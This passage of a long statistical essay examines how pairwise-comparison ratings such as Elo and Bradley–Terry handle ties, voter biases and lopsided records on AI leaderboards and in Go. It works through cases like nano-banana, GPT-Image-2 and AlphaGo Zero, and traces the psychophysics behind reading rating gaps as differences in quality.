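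The Bradley–Terry errors are not directly comparable with the others, because that model predicts only two outcomes. Among the Rao–Kupper versions, using ten parameters per model halved the held-out error for ties. Using 20 further improved the fit to the full data, but the held-out error was almost as large as with a single ν, a clear case of overfitting. According to the paper's introduction, the new method cuts errors for ties by two orders of magnitude. The paper's comparison of each model's total wins, losses and ties supports a reduction of about that size, but the errors for individual pairs fell much less.

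The choice of formula barely affected the order of the models. The rankings from any two of the 30 configurations had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.96. This agreement doesn't show that estimates of large gaps are accurate, since the 461-point and 684-point estimates above would both put the same model first.

### Whether a tie means that two models are equal

Counting a draw as half a win pulls two ratings together, which makes sense if draws happen mainly between models of similar strength. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that they do. They replayed about 160,000 battles from three Arena datasets in order, predicting each result before updating the ratings. Between 30% and 40% of the battles were draws. Skipping the rating update after each draw improved predictions by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending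 on the rating system. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not help.

They also asked GPT-4.1 to label 3,000 prompts. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The rating gap had little effect, and draws were less common only in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, by 4% to 11%. This is evidence against both tie formulas, in which draws become much rarer as the gap grows, although few gaps in these datasets would have been as large as a dominant model's.

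Dropping ties from the fit would make a dominant model's rating less stable. Suppose a model has 989 wins, ten ties and one loss. Its lead is 888 points if ties count as half-wins but 1,198 if they are dropped, and the larger figure depends on the single loss. The gain in accuracy from dropping ties is weak evidence for doing so, because predicting the winner of a lopsided battle only requires ranking the two models correctly, which both estimates do. A better approach would be to model how the prompt affects the chance of a tie, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues recommend.

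### Battles that admit no ties

Since May 2026, Arena's ratings have included battles converted from ordinary chats. In these battles, users can choose one answer or skip. Arena discards the skips, so every vote it counts from these battles is a win for one model.

Rating gaps could widen if voters skip instead of choosing a tie, even if the models and the voters' tastes stay the same. Suppose that in standard battles a model wins 70%, ties 25% and loses 5% against some opponent. With ties counted as half-wins, it scores 82.5% and leads by 269 points. If everyone in converted chats who would have chosen a tie skips instead, the model wins 70 of every 75 counted votes there, which implies a lead of 458 points. If a fifth of the votes on this pair came from converted chats, the combined lead would be 297 points.

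If people who saw no difference picked an answer at random, the score would still be 82.5% and the gap would not widen. The claim that some of them skip instead, which widens gaps, is an inference from the voting options. Arena announced only that scores might shift slightly as it added older votes. The converted chats also contain longer and harder prompts, which could widen gaps.

Arena found two biases in these votes. Voters favoured the model on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. In the text, vision, search and document leaderboards, Arena now corrects for both by adding terms to the fit:

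log-odds that the left model wins = difference in strength + position effect + same-organisation effect

The first effect applies only in converted chats, and the second only when one of the models comes from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier answers. The fit estimates both effects along with the models' strengths, so a developer should not gain an advantage from having models that are popular in ordinary chats.

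These corrections assume that a bias multiplies the odds by the same factor in every battle, which may not hold for lopsided pairs. Suppose 5% of voters always click the left answer. Between equal models, the left one wins 52.5% of the time, an advantage of 17 points. If the model on the right is one that the other voters prefer 99% of the time, it loses about 6% of its battles, because the 5% always vote against it. Applying the same 17-point correction would predict a loss rate of only 1.1%.

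### Stricter voters and smaller gaps

Arena also counts a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, so the measured gap between two models can shrink when voters become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only pairs of models whose versions had not changed, such as dated releases and models with fixed open weights. For the same pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%.

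Harder prompts do not seem to explain the rise. It was still 1.63 points a month after the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty. It also appeared in individual voters' choices over time, and voters who joined later were stricter from their first vote. Voters probably came to expect more as models improved, although the data cannot distinguish this from closer scrutiny of the answers.

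The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ordinary ties stayed the same. When voters chose an answer in 2024, they picked the stronger model's about 66.5% of the time, with no trend over the year. The models' relative standing was therefore stable, but the half-win rule would still have reduced their rating gaps.

Between January and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by about 14 points. The following calculation shows what that would do if the share of votes for one of the answers fell from 70% to 56%:

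| Stronger model's share of votes for one answer | Gap before | Gap after | Gap from those votes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.5% | 82 | 65 | 119 |
| 90% | 220 | 168 | 382 |

The more lopsided pair loses 52 points even though voters' preferences between the two models have not changed. The effect might be smaller for a dominant model, since voters are less likely to reject both answers when one is very good, but the trend was about the same for the strongest third of pairs as for the weakest.

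Chen and colleagues suggest asking two questions in every battle: which answer is better, and whether each answer is acceptable. Changing standards would barely affect responses to the first question, and the second would record whether people are satisfied. People who see no difference would still have to choose, so some comparisons would be random, which would limit large gaps as described above.

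### Cycles and more than one strength

The formula can also fail because voters disagree about what makes an answer good. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank models A, B and C in these orders:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

A beats B in two-thirds of battles, B beats C in two-thirds, and C beats A in two-thirds. Each result implies a 120-point gap, but if all pairs meet equally often, the fit gives the three models the same rating. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of strengths can reproduce such a cycle.

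A model that beats every rival cannot be part of a cycle, but disagreement among voters still limits its rating. If 5% of voters always prefer the plainer style of a weaker model, the stronger one can win at most 95% of battles, which corresponds to a lead of 512 points. The limit rises to 636 points if those 5% vote at random instead, because they then choose the stronger model half the time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a single ranking with random errors could explain inconsistent choices. Under such a ranking, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. The researchers had seven language models choose repeatedly between jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every case, the choices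 broke this rule by more than chance could explain. A mixture of several consistent rankings predicted new choices better than one ranking did. The same method also found the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings in human answers to the moral dilemmas, so votes on a leaderboard could plausibly have a similar structure.

Another approach gives each model two scores, u and v. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, developed the version that Wang and colleagues later used to compare Inclusion Arena with Chatbot Arena:

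log-odds that A beats B = u_A × v_B − v_A × u_B

If v is 1 for every model, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Letting v vary allows the gap between distant models to differ from the sum of the gaps along the way. In an earlier example, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A beat C only 80% of the time, which no set of ratings could match. Two scores per model match all three results exactly:

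| Model | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1.10 | 0.63 |

Six scores can fit any three win rates, so the exact match is not evidence that the model is right. Evidence from real data is mixed. Bertrand and colleagues report much better predictions for tables of results from real games. But Tang, Wang and Jin compared rating systems on eight datasets, including Arena's, and found that ordinary Elo often predicted win rates better than more complex systems did, even where tests rejected the Bradley–Terry formula.

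In a 2025 study, Ameli and colleagues also tested some rating models that allow correlations between the performances of the models being ranked. Adding these correlations to the Bradley–Terry model raised the number of parameters from 129 to 645 and cut the error on the full data from 29.7 to 17.4. On held-out data, the error fell only from 27.4 to 27.1, so most of the improvement was overfitting.

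These results are averages over all pairs, and extra dimensions are probably even harder to estimate for a dominant model. A model that has lost ten of 1,000 battles against 20 opponents has lost an average of half a battle to each, which is too little data to show whether some opponents are unusually good against it.

A simpler check is to leave some lopsided battles out of the fit and compare their predicted and actual losses. In 1,000 battles with a predicted win rate of 99%, the favourite should lose about ten. If 5% of the votes were random, it would lose about 34. Extra losses spread evenly across opponents would suggest random votes or easy prompts. Allowing for those would then improve the fit more than adding a second strength score. If most of the extra losses came against one or two opponents, a second score would be worth trying.

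## Recorded cases of dominance

Arena announced record leads of 171 points for one image model in August 2025 and 242 points for another in April 2026. These leads imply win rates of 73% and 80% against the runner-up, so neither model came close to winning every battle. Perfect records are easier to find in games. The Go program AlphaGo Zero beat a predecessor 100–0 in 2017, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had won all seven of its matches on a strategy benchmark by June 2026.

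### Nano-banana's 171-point lead

Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image appeared on Arena under the codename "nano-banana" before its public release in August 2025. It led the image-editing leaderboard, where users supply a picture and describe the change they want. LMArena's *What is Nano Banana?* calls its 171-point lead the largest in Arena's history and reports over 5 million total votes during the test, including more than 2.5 million for this model.

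The 2.5 million votes probably count every battle nano-banana took part in, not just its wins. LMArena's *Image Edit Arena* (2025), dated 3 December, lists vote counts for the models that add up to 34 million but a total of only 19.5 million, so each battle must count towards both models. Nano-banana had 9.3 million votes by then, so it was still in almost half of all battles.

With this many votes, random error and penalties have little effect on the rating gap. If all 2.5 million battles had been against the runner-up, the 95% margin on the gap would have been about ±0.5 points. A penalty of half the squared strength would have changed the gap by less than a thousandth of a point.

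The published margins are wider than this. In December, nano-banana's margin was ±4 points, while that of a model with only 62,000 votes was ±5. This is probably because reweighting keeps millions of extra votes on common pairs from narrowing the interval much.

The runner-up in August was FLUX Kontext, from the German company Black Forest Labs, according to XAGI Labs' *nano-banana is Gemini‑2.5‑Flash‑Image, beating Flux Kontext by 170 Elo*. Nano-banana's lead over it later shrank. The table uses the higher-rated version, FLUX.1 Kontext max, with ratings from LMArena for 17 December and OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) for February:

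| Date | Nano-banana | FLUX.1 Kontext max | Gap | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | – | – | 171 | 73% |
| 3 December 2025 | 1,323 | 1,193 | 130 | 68% |
| 17 December 2025 | 1,322 | 1,193 | 129 | 68% |
| February 2026 | 1,313 | 1,190 | 123 | 67% |

If the August runner-up was the other version, FLUX.1 Kontext pro, the gap still fell from 171 points to 138 in early December and 128 in February. The fall is too large to be random error, since the December margins of error were ±4 points for nano-banana and ±3 for each version of FLUX.1 Kontext.

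If the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly true and voters' tastes had stayed the same, new opponents and extra votes would not have moved the gap this much, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed. The leaderboard grew from 21 models in early December to 36 in February, but most of the fall in the gap came before December, so those 15 additions explain little of it.

The voters may also have changed. A week after the launch, Arena noticed that the extra traffic from nano-banana had brought image-generation requests into its separate vision leaderboard, where models could only reply in text. Newcomers who came to try nano-banana may have had different tastes and requests from Arena's regular users.

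The gap also depended on the task. In February, nano-banana led FLUX.1 Kontext max by 123 points in image editing but by only 81 in text-to-image generation, where the lead implies a 61% win rate. The votes are strong evidence that users preferred nano-banana to this rival, but they don't establish 171 points as a lasting measure of that preference.

### GPT-Image-2's 242-point lead

On 21 April 2026, Arena (2026) announced that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had taken first place on all three of its image leaderboards:

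| Leaderboard | GPT-Image-2 | Lead over second place | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | 1,512 | 242 | 80% |
| Single-image editing | 1,513 | 125 | 67% |
| Multi-image editing | 1,464 | 90 | 63% |

Arena wrote of the text-to-image lead that no model had "dominated Image Arena with margins this wide". In February, the lead on that leaderboard had been 11 points.

On 5 May, two weeks after the announcement, Arena updated the model's image scores. According to its changelog, the new score reflected "Arena's full user base", and scores would stabilise as public use grew. This implies that the April score came from only some of Arena's users, though Arena did not identify them there.

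By the summer, GPT-Image-2's text-to-image rating was 1,386, down 126 points from April, according to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update with Video API*. The model still ranked first, but its lead over second place was at most 136 points, since the fifth-placed model had 1,250. Its implied win rate against the second-placed model had fallen from 80% to 69% or less.

GPT-Image-2 fell while an established rival, Google's Nano Banana Pro, stayed roughly level, with a text-to-image rating of about 1,235 in February and 1,245 in the summer. The whole scale had therefore not moved down.

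Bad luck in a small sample is also an unlikely explanation. Even with 1,000 votes, the minimum for Arena's leaderboard, a model that wins 80% of its battles would have a margin of error of about ±27 points before reweighting. Choosing the best of several private versions would typically add less than that to its rating.

Early voters could have differed enough from the full user base to explain a fall this large. For example, they might have asked more often for pictures containing text, or for other things the new model did especially well. But the 5 May update may not account for all 126 points, because Arena also began counting votes from converted chats a week later.

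GPT-Image-2's rating on the multi-image editing leaderboard fell only slightly, from 1,464 in April to 1,455 on 16 November, according to Arena (2026). Its lead over Google's Nano Banana 2 went from 90 points to 83. Whatever made the early text-to-image votes unusual had little lasting effect here, so general enthusiasm for the new model is not a good explanation on its own.

The April votes show that GPT-Image-2 was the best text-to-image model on Arena, and later votes confirm it. But the 242-point lead reflected the preferences of the first group of voters, and its confidence interval could not account for how much the lead would shrink when a wider group voted.

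### Leads on current leaderboards

Leads were much smaller in November 2026. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results by the Chinese technology site IT之家, covers the text and web-development leaderboards for 16–22 November. The image figures are Arena's own from 16 November.

| Leaderboard | Leader | Second place | Lead | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | 7 | 51% |
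| Web development | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 51% |
| Multi-image editing | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 52 | 57% |

The first two leads are smaller than their margins of error. On the text leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon's rating had a margin of ±10 points from 4,262 votes, and Gemini 4 Argon's had a margin of ±5 from 27,193. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the 7-point lead is about ±11. On the web-development leaderboard, the margin on the 5-point lead is about ±19.

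The web-development leader had only 2,042 votes, and in a week its rating had dropped 14 points, almost three times its lead. GPT-Image-2's early fall is a reason to be cautious about any newcomer at the top, even one whose lead exceeds the margin of error.

The image leader, Sunburst, had a clearer lead of 52 points, but the second-placed model was also from OpenAI. Sunburst led the best model from another developer, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7, by 69 points, which implies a 60% win rate. When Sunburst and Flare joined the text-to-image leaderboard in September, they had about 3,000 votes each, and either could have ranked first or second, according to The Rundown AI. GPT-Image-2 had 78,731 votes by then.

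### AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 match

One version of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, beat its predecessor AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after training for three days. A second version, which had a neural network with twice as many blocks and trained for 40 days, received a rating of 5,185. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) reports both results.

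The conditions were different too. The match gave each side two hours plus overtime, while the ratings came from a separate tournament with five seconds per move. The ratings were:

| Program | Rating | Lead over the next program | Predicted losses to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 | 327 | 1 in 8 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,119 | 1 in 628 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 595 | 1 in 32 |
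| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | – | – |

The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. On the usual Elo scale, this means odds of 10^(1446/400), or about 4,120 to 1, so AlphaGo Zero should lose roughly one game in 4,100.

The formula printed in the manuscript uses powers of e with a constant of 1/400, which would predict one loss in 38 games, but the ratings appear to use powers of ten. Silver and colleagues write that a 200-point gap means a 75% chance of winning, which fits powers of ten (76%) and not powers of e (62%). The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 in a 100-game match. Their 327-point gap predicts 87 wins with powers of ten and 69 with powers of e.

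A hundred games are too few to establish a loss rate of one in 4,100, which is what a 1,446-point Elo lead implies. A program with that lead would win all 100 games about 98% of the time, but one with an 800-point lead would still do so 37% of the time. The exact lower confidence limit on the lead after a 100–0 record is only 570 points. Observing about ten losses at a 1,446-point lead would take about 41,000 games.

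The version that played the match had a much lower rating than 5,185. A table in the Go forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* puts it at about 4,350 on DeepMind's scale, or 611 points above AlphaGo Lee. At that gap, the program would lose about three games in 100 on average and have a 5% chance of winning all 100. The rating is therefore just about compatible with the result, and longer thinking time may have widened the gap in the match.

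Silver and colleagues calculated the ratings with BayesElo, a free program that combines game results with a prior. They held AlphaGo Fan and three older Go programs at ratings from earlier work, which fixed the lower part of the scale. They also included AlphaGo's matches against the professional players Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. They write that without these matches, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". A program can consistently beat a closely related one without having the same advantage over unrelated opponents.

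BayesElo's prior reduces the rating gaps that lopsided records produce. In *Bayesian Elo Rating*, Coulom shows that the program gives a gap of 82 points after one win and 338 after ten straight wins. Adding two fictitious wins and two fictitious losses gives a similar gap of 311 points for a 10–0 record, and 683 for a 100–0 record. A prior of roughly this strength would therefore give the famous 100–0 match a gap of less than half the published 1,446 points.

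The rest has to come from other games, and the least certain part is the 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Lee. No player in the tournament had a rating between theirs, so the estimate depends on games in which an upset should happen only once in 628. If the prior adds two fictitious wins and two fictitious losses, even a perfect record against a single opponent would need about 1,250 games to reach that gap. Unless the tournament was very long, a few upsets or the prior could have moved the estimate by hundreds of points.

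The prior matters much less on a list with many closely spaced players. In the chess-programming thread *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)*, a user reduced BayesElo's prior from its default of 2 to 0.1 on a large database of games between chess engines. The gap between the top and bottom ratings rose only from 1,392 points to 1,400. Estimating the settings for draws and White's advantage from the data widened it more, to 1,498.

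### GPT-5.5's seven wins

Age of LLM is a strategy game in which two language models try to destroy each other's base on a small map, with most of the enemy's units hidden. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) reports 54 matches played among 15 models by 18 June. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, while second-placed Gemini Flash 3.5 won eight and lost two.

Ricci gives an exact 95% interval of 59% to 100% for GPT-5.5's win rate. If its opponents had all been equally strong, the lower limit would correspond to a lead of 64 Elo points over them, and the lead would have no upper limit. An average model would win seven even matches in a row less than 1% of the time. But if 15 equal models each played seven matches, the chance that at least one finished undefeated would be about 11%, so the leaderboard's best record is weaker evidence than it seems.

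To allow for differences between opponents, Ricci also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, counting draws as half a win, and calculated intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples. GPT-5.5 never lost, so it has no finite maximum-likelihood rating in any resample. Gemini Flash 3.5 and third-placed MiniMax M3 lost two matches each, so each would also be undefeated in about 13% of resamples.

Ricci describes the intervals as very wide and notes that those of the top three models overlap. Any finite interval for GPT-5.5 must come from a penalty, a prior or the point at which the program stopped, but Ricci's description of the fit does not mention which. The choice would matter a great deal for a 7–0 record against equally strong opponents:

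| Remedy | Rating gap after 7–0 |
|---|---|
| Half the squared strength | 242 |
| Newman's prior | 361 |
| Firth's correction | 470 |
| 0.01 times the squared strength | 759 |

The bottom of the leaderboard has the same problem. Grok 4.3 lost all four of its matches and Kimi 2.6 lost all five, so maximum likelihood sets no lower limit on either rating. Since both models lost every match, they cannot have played each other, and without a prior or penalty the results do not determine which is weaker. Grok 4.3 would also be missing from about 1.6% of resamples.

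Ricci acknowledges most of these limits. He presents the leaderboard as a preliminary description, not as one of the paper's contributions, and warns against reading GPT-5.5's record as "established invincibility". The Bradley–Terry ranking agrees almost perfectly with the ranking by points per match, but Ricci explains that this is expected with so few matches and does not show that either ranking is reliable.

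Ricci also concedes that the schedule was uneven. Models played between three and 15 matches, and the pairings were meant to fill out the leaderboard, not to compare every pair. GPT-5.5 met at most half of its 14 possible opponents. The models' choices were also partly random, so the same match could end differently if repeated, and the rules changed during the tests.

For a stable ranking, Ricci recommends at least 20 matches per pair, with the models swapping sides. With 15 models, this would take 2,100 matches, and each model would play 280. If GPT-5.5 won all 280, the exact lower limit on its lead would rise from 64 points to about 750.

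### Games, directness and penalties

The four cases differ greatly in how much evidence lies behind the gap:

| Case | Games or votes | Directness of the comparison | Effect of a penalty or prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-banana, 171 points | 2.5 million | Pooled across opponents | Under 0.001 points |
| GPT-Image-2, 242 points | At least 1,000 | Pooled across opponents | A few points at most |
| AlphaGo Zero, 1,446 points | 100 direct games, played by an earlier version | Linked through AlphaGo Master and other programs | Possibly hundreds of points |
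| GPT-5.5, undefeated | 7 | At most 7 of 14 opponents | Makes the gap finite and sets its size |

The penalty matters little for nano-banana because the model probably lost hundreds of thousands of comparisons, while AlphaGo Zero lost no games in its match and GPT-5.5 has no losses in its record.

More votes did not prevent other errors in the image models' ratings. Nano-banana's lead fell by at least 33 points by December, more than 60 times the margin of error that 2.5 million direct votes would have given. GPT-Image-2's rating fell by more than 100 points as its public use widened. For leaderboards of this size, checking whether the gap holds across groups of users and sets of opponents is more useful than refining the penalty.

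AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master is better evidence for the size of a gap than either perfect record. It was a direct match under fixed conditions, and Zero's 11 losses allow an estimate of 363 points, with a margin of about ±109. Applied to this match, the four remedies in the GPT-5.5 table would give between 332 and 362 points. But the two programs shared most of their design, so the match may overstate how much their results would differ against an unrelated opponent.

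## Whether a large gap means a much better model

A vote records which answer someone preferred, but not how strong the preference was. Many readers still take a large rating gap to mean a large difference in quality. The justification is an argument from psychology and economics:

1. Voters perceive the quality of each answer with some random error and choose the answer that seems better.
2. The random error has the same spread for every pair of models.
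3. A model's chance of winning therefore rises with its advantage in quality, along the same curve for every pair. Anyone who knows the curve can convert a win rate back into an advantage.

The third step follows if the other two are true. But the spread of the error probably differs between pairs, and the conversion fails completely when one model always wins.

### From Fechner to Debreu

Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation, argued in 1860 that equal ratios between physical stimuli feel like equal differences, so going from 100 to 110 grams would feel like the same increase as going from 200 to 220. From this he derived a law that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Dzhafarov and Colonius defend his two derivations as mathematically valid and point out that neither uses just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes people can detect. But if these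 smallest changes are also proportional to the stimulus, the number of just-noticeable steps between two stimuli roughly measures how different they feel, and how easily people detect a difference can be used to measure how large it feels.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone extended this idea in 1927 to things with no physical scale, such as handwriting. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, assumed that the perceived value of an object fluctuates around an average, and defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow a bell curve. The law is

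difference in quality = z × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the win rate (0.67 for 75% and 2.33 for 99%), σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the two objects' perceived values, and r is the correlation between their fluctuations. In the simplest version, all spreads are equal and r is zero. The square root is then a constant, so the win rate alone determines the difference. Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling".

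R. Duncan Luce reached the Bradley–Terry formula in 1959 without mentioning perception. Luce's choice axiom, as Fang and colleagues explain, holds that the relative likelihood of choosing one option over another doesn't depend on which other options are available. Luce proved that if the axiom holds and no option always beats another, each option can be assigned a positive number so that people choose options in proportion to these numbers. Random errors with a skewed distribution called the Gumbel lead to the same formula. But the axiom concerns only how often people choose each option, so votes could satisfy it perfectly without showing how much better one model is.

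Gerard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) showed when choices can define a scale of differences. The main condition is that if A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then A must beat C at least as often as B beats D. Debreu also assumed that for every win rate between two observed ones, some option achieves it. Under these conditions there is a scale on which a larger difference always means a higher win rate, and only its zero and its unit are arbitrary. *Time will tell* (2018), a study of noisy choices, traces the "Fechnerian" models economists now use back to this result.

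No leaderboard has a model at every level of strength, and the widest gap is usually just below a dominant model. Debreu's theorem also doesn't establish what the differences mean. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) distinguishes how strongly someone prefers one option from how easily they can compare the two. A single scale can represent both only if people care most about the result in the comparisons they find easy.

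### Differences that voters always notice

According to an old principle, usually credited to George Fullerton and James McKeen Cattell, two differences are equal if people notice them equally often, unless they always or never notice them. The exception is necessary because a difference that people always notice could be almost any size. For example, people can always tell 100 grams from 200 and 100 grams from 500, but the two differences are not equal.

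A dominant model falls under this exception. In *The Psychophysics of Movement* (1892), Cattell and Fullerton summarised more than 20,000 judgments and described both problems that such a model causes. If an observer makes very few mistakes, one chance result greatly affects the average. If the observer makes none, the experiment has found a perceptible difference but gives no measure of how well people perceive it. On a leaderboard, the dominant model's losses correspond to the observer's mistakes.

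*Algorithmic Decision Processes*, a 2023 paper, makes a similar distinction with two scales. The first sorts options into levels, and people always choose an option on a higher level over one on a lower level. The second measures distances, but only between options on the same level. An undefeated model would be on a level of its own, so its distance from its rivals could not be measured.

When voters nearly always notice a difference, its estimated size depends on the assumed curve. Cattell and Fullerton found that nine people could correctly compare weights of about 100 grams 75% of the time when the weights differed by an average of 6.2 grams. They put the difference needed for 99% accuracy at about 21 grams, which matches a bell curve. The logistic curve behind Elo ratings would give 26 grams. The next table applies both curves to win rates, with the bell curve scaled to agree with Elo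 at 75%:

| Win rate | Gap on the logistic curve | Gap on the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 191 | 191 |
| 90% | 382 | 363 |
| 99% | 798 | 658 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 874 |
| 99.99% | 1,600 | 1,052 |

The two curves predict nearly the same results for close matches, so those matches cannot show which curve is right for lopsided ones. Fang and colleagues mention a mathematical reason to prefer the logistic curve. Of all the sets of win rates that give each model the same average score, the logistic curve's set makes results the least predictable and so adds the fewest assumptions. This makes the curve a sensible default, but does not provide evidence about how voters perceive quality.

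Thurstone also gave lopsided results less weight. With the same number of judgments, a proportion of 55% gets nearly nine times as much weight as one of 99%.

### Comparisons with different amounts of noise

Thurstone knew that the equal-spread premise could fail. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he imagined several hundred judges comparing three handwriting specimens. The spread of their judgments is 1.5 times as large for specimen B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. If B is one unit better than A, and C is one and a half units better than B, judges prefer the better specimen 71% of the time in both comparisons. Elo would assign both differences about 156 points.

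Suppose models B and C are equally good on average, but judges disagree much more about C. They might prefer B to a weaker model 90% of the time and C to the same model only 70% of the time. These rates imply Elo leads of 382 and 147 points over the weaker model, although B and C would split their direct comparisons evenly. Similarly, a model that gives consistently decent answers could gain a larger lead over weak rivals than an erratic model of equal average quality.

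*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) represents such differences with a separate number for how hard a comparison is. In a simple version, the log-odds equal the difference in quality divided by the difficulty. Doubling the difficulty would reduce a 798-point gap to 399 points without any change in the models' quality.

Harder comparisons can make votes more responsive to quality. If a model's advantage grows by 10%, its win rate rises from 99.0% to 99.4% in the easy comparison, but from 90.9% to 92.6% in one twice as difficult. Some noise is useful for measuring a large advantage, because the win rate of a model that almost never loses has little room to rise.

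### A model with one fewer typo

A model can be rated far above another even when few people would call it much better. For example, if models A and B always give identical answers, except that each of B's contains one extra typo, careful voters will prefer A every time. A then has no finite maximum-likelihood rating, and after 1,000 battles Newman's prior (one fictitious win and one fictitious loss) would put it 1,200 points ahead of B.

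Less careful voters would produce a finite gap. In this table, voters who miss the typo choose at random:

| Voters who notice the typo | A's win rate | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 70 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 95% | 512 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 920 |
| 100% | 100% | No finite estimate |

The typo is equally unimportant in every row. The gap measures how reliably voters detect it.

Under Thurstone's formula, the argument fails because the two answers are otherwise identical. A voter who likes one will like the other almost as much, so the correlation r is close to 1 and the errors nearly cancel. If the spreads are equal, a 99% win rate requires a difference in quality of 3.3 standard deviations when r is 0, but only 0.33 when r is 0.99. Thurstone considered zero correlation a safe assumption for complex specimens, but it seems unsafe for two versions of one AI model, which often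 give similar answers, so a small improvement between versions could produce a large gap.

### A model that is far better on a tenth of prompts

Now consider a model that gives far better answers on a tenth of prompts, where it wins every vote, and indistinguishable answers on the rest, where it wins half. Its overall win rate is

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%

which gives it a lead of 35 points. On those prompts it might find a serious bug that its rival misses, or correctly identify a dangerous drug interaction. If its answers there became twice as useful, the gap would stay at 35 points, because it already wins all those votes.

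The rating gap mainly measures how often the model has an advantage. A separate rating for difficult prompts would show that the model wins nearly every comparison on them, but not how much better its answers are.

The less important of the two upgrades produces the larger rating gap. Removing a typo produces an unlimited gap, while fixing serious errors on one prompt in ten produces a smaller gap than many of those between neighbouring versions of a model.

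### Whether a forecast is enough

Defenders of Elo can reply that a rating gap is only a forecast of votes. Chess players use ratings to predict games, and don't need them to measure how much better one player understands chess. An operator choosing between two chatbots may only want the one that users will prefer more often. On this view, the typo example is not an objection, because users would choose the corrected answer every time.

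This is a good defence of ratings for closely matched models that have met often. With a 35-point lead, the predicted win rate is 55%, and a few thousand battles are enough to test that. Luce's axiom also supports this narrower reading, because it is about choices, not quality.

For lopsided pairs, the defence justifies the prediction that one model will win but gives little meaning to the size of its lead. Someone who sends 100 prompts would hardly notice whether the lead was 800 points or 1,600, and the second 800 points depend heavily on the prior and the assumed curve.

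The forecast can be badly wrong for a different opponent. Suppose B, the model with the typo, beats a third model, C, in 60% of battles, which gives B a 70-point lead over C. If A has met only B and leads it by 1,200 points, the ratings imply that A will beat C 99.9% of the time. But A should also win only about 60% of its battles with C, because one typo hardly matters when two answers differ in many other ways.

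Direct battles between A and C would reveal the error but not fix the scale. If all three pairs met equally often, the fit would put A about 269 points above B and C about 53 points above B, even though B beats C 60% of the time. These results violate Debreu's condition, so no rating scale can represent them.

### Answer length and formatting

Real models can also win votes through features that some users would consider minor. In August 2024, LMSYS introduced style control to estimate how much answer length and formatting affected Chatbot Arena. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: answer length, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The fit becomes

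log-odds that A beats B = difference in strength + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

The length difference is

(A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length)

with length measured in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens have a difference of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens have a difference of 0.33. The regression estimates the style coefficients together with the models' strengths. If a longer answer raised the log-odds by 1 in every battle between two otherwise equal models, the ordinary fit would give the wordier model a 174-point lead, and style control could remove it.

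GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with chatgpt-4o-latest, and Llama-3.1-405B climbed to third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

These shifts suggest that style accounted for part of some models' success, but they do not prove that longer answers won because of their length. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also have better content, for example when a model explains its reasoning. Adjusting for length could therefore remove some real quality. They planned randomised trials to separate the effects of length and content. The models near the top also had similar ratings, so the changes in rank do not show that style alone could make a model dominant.

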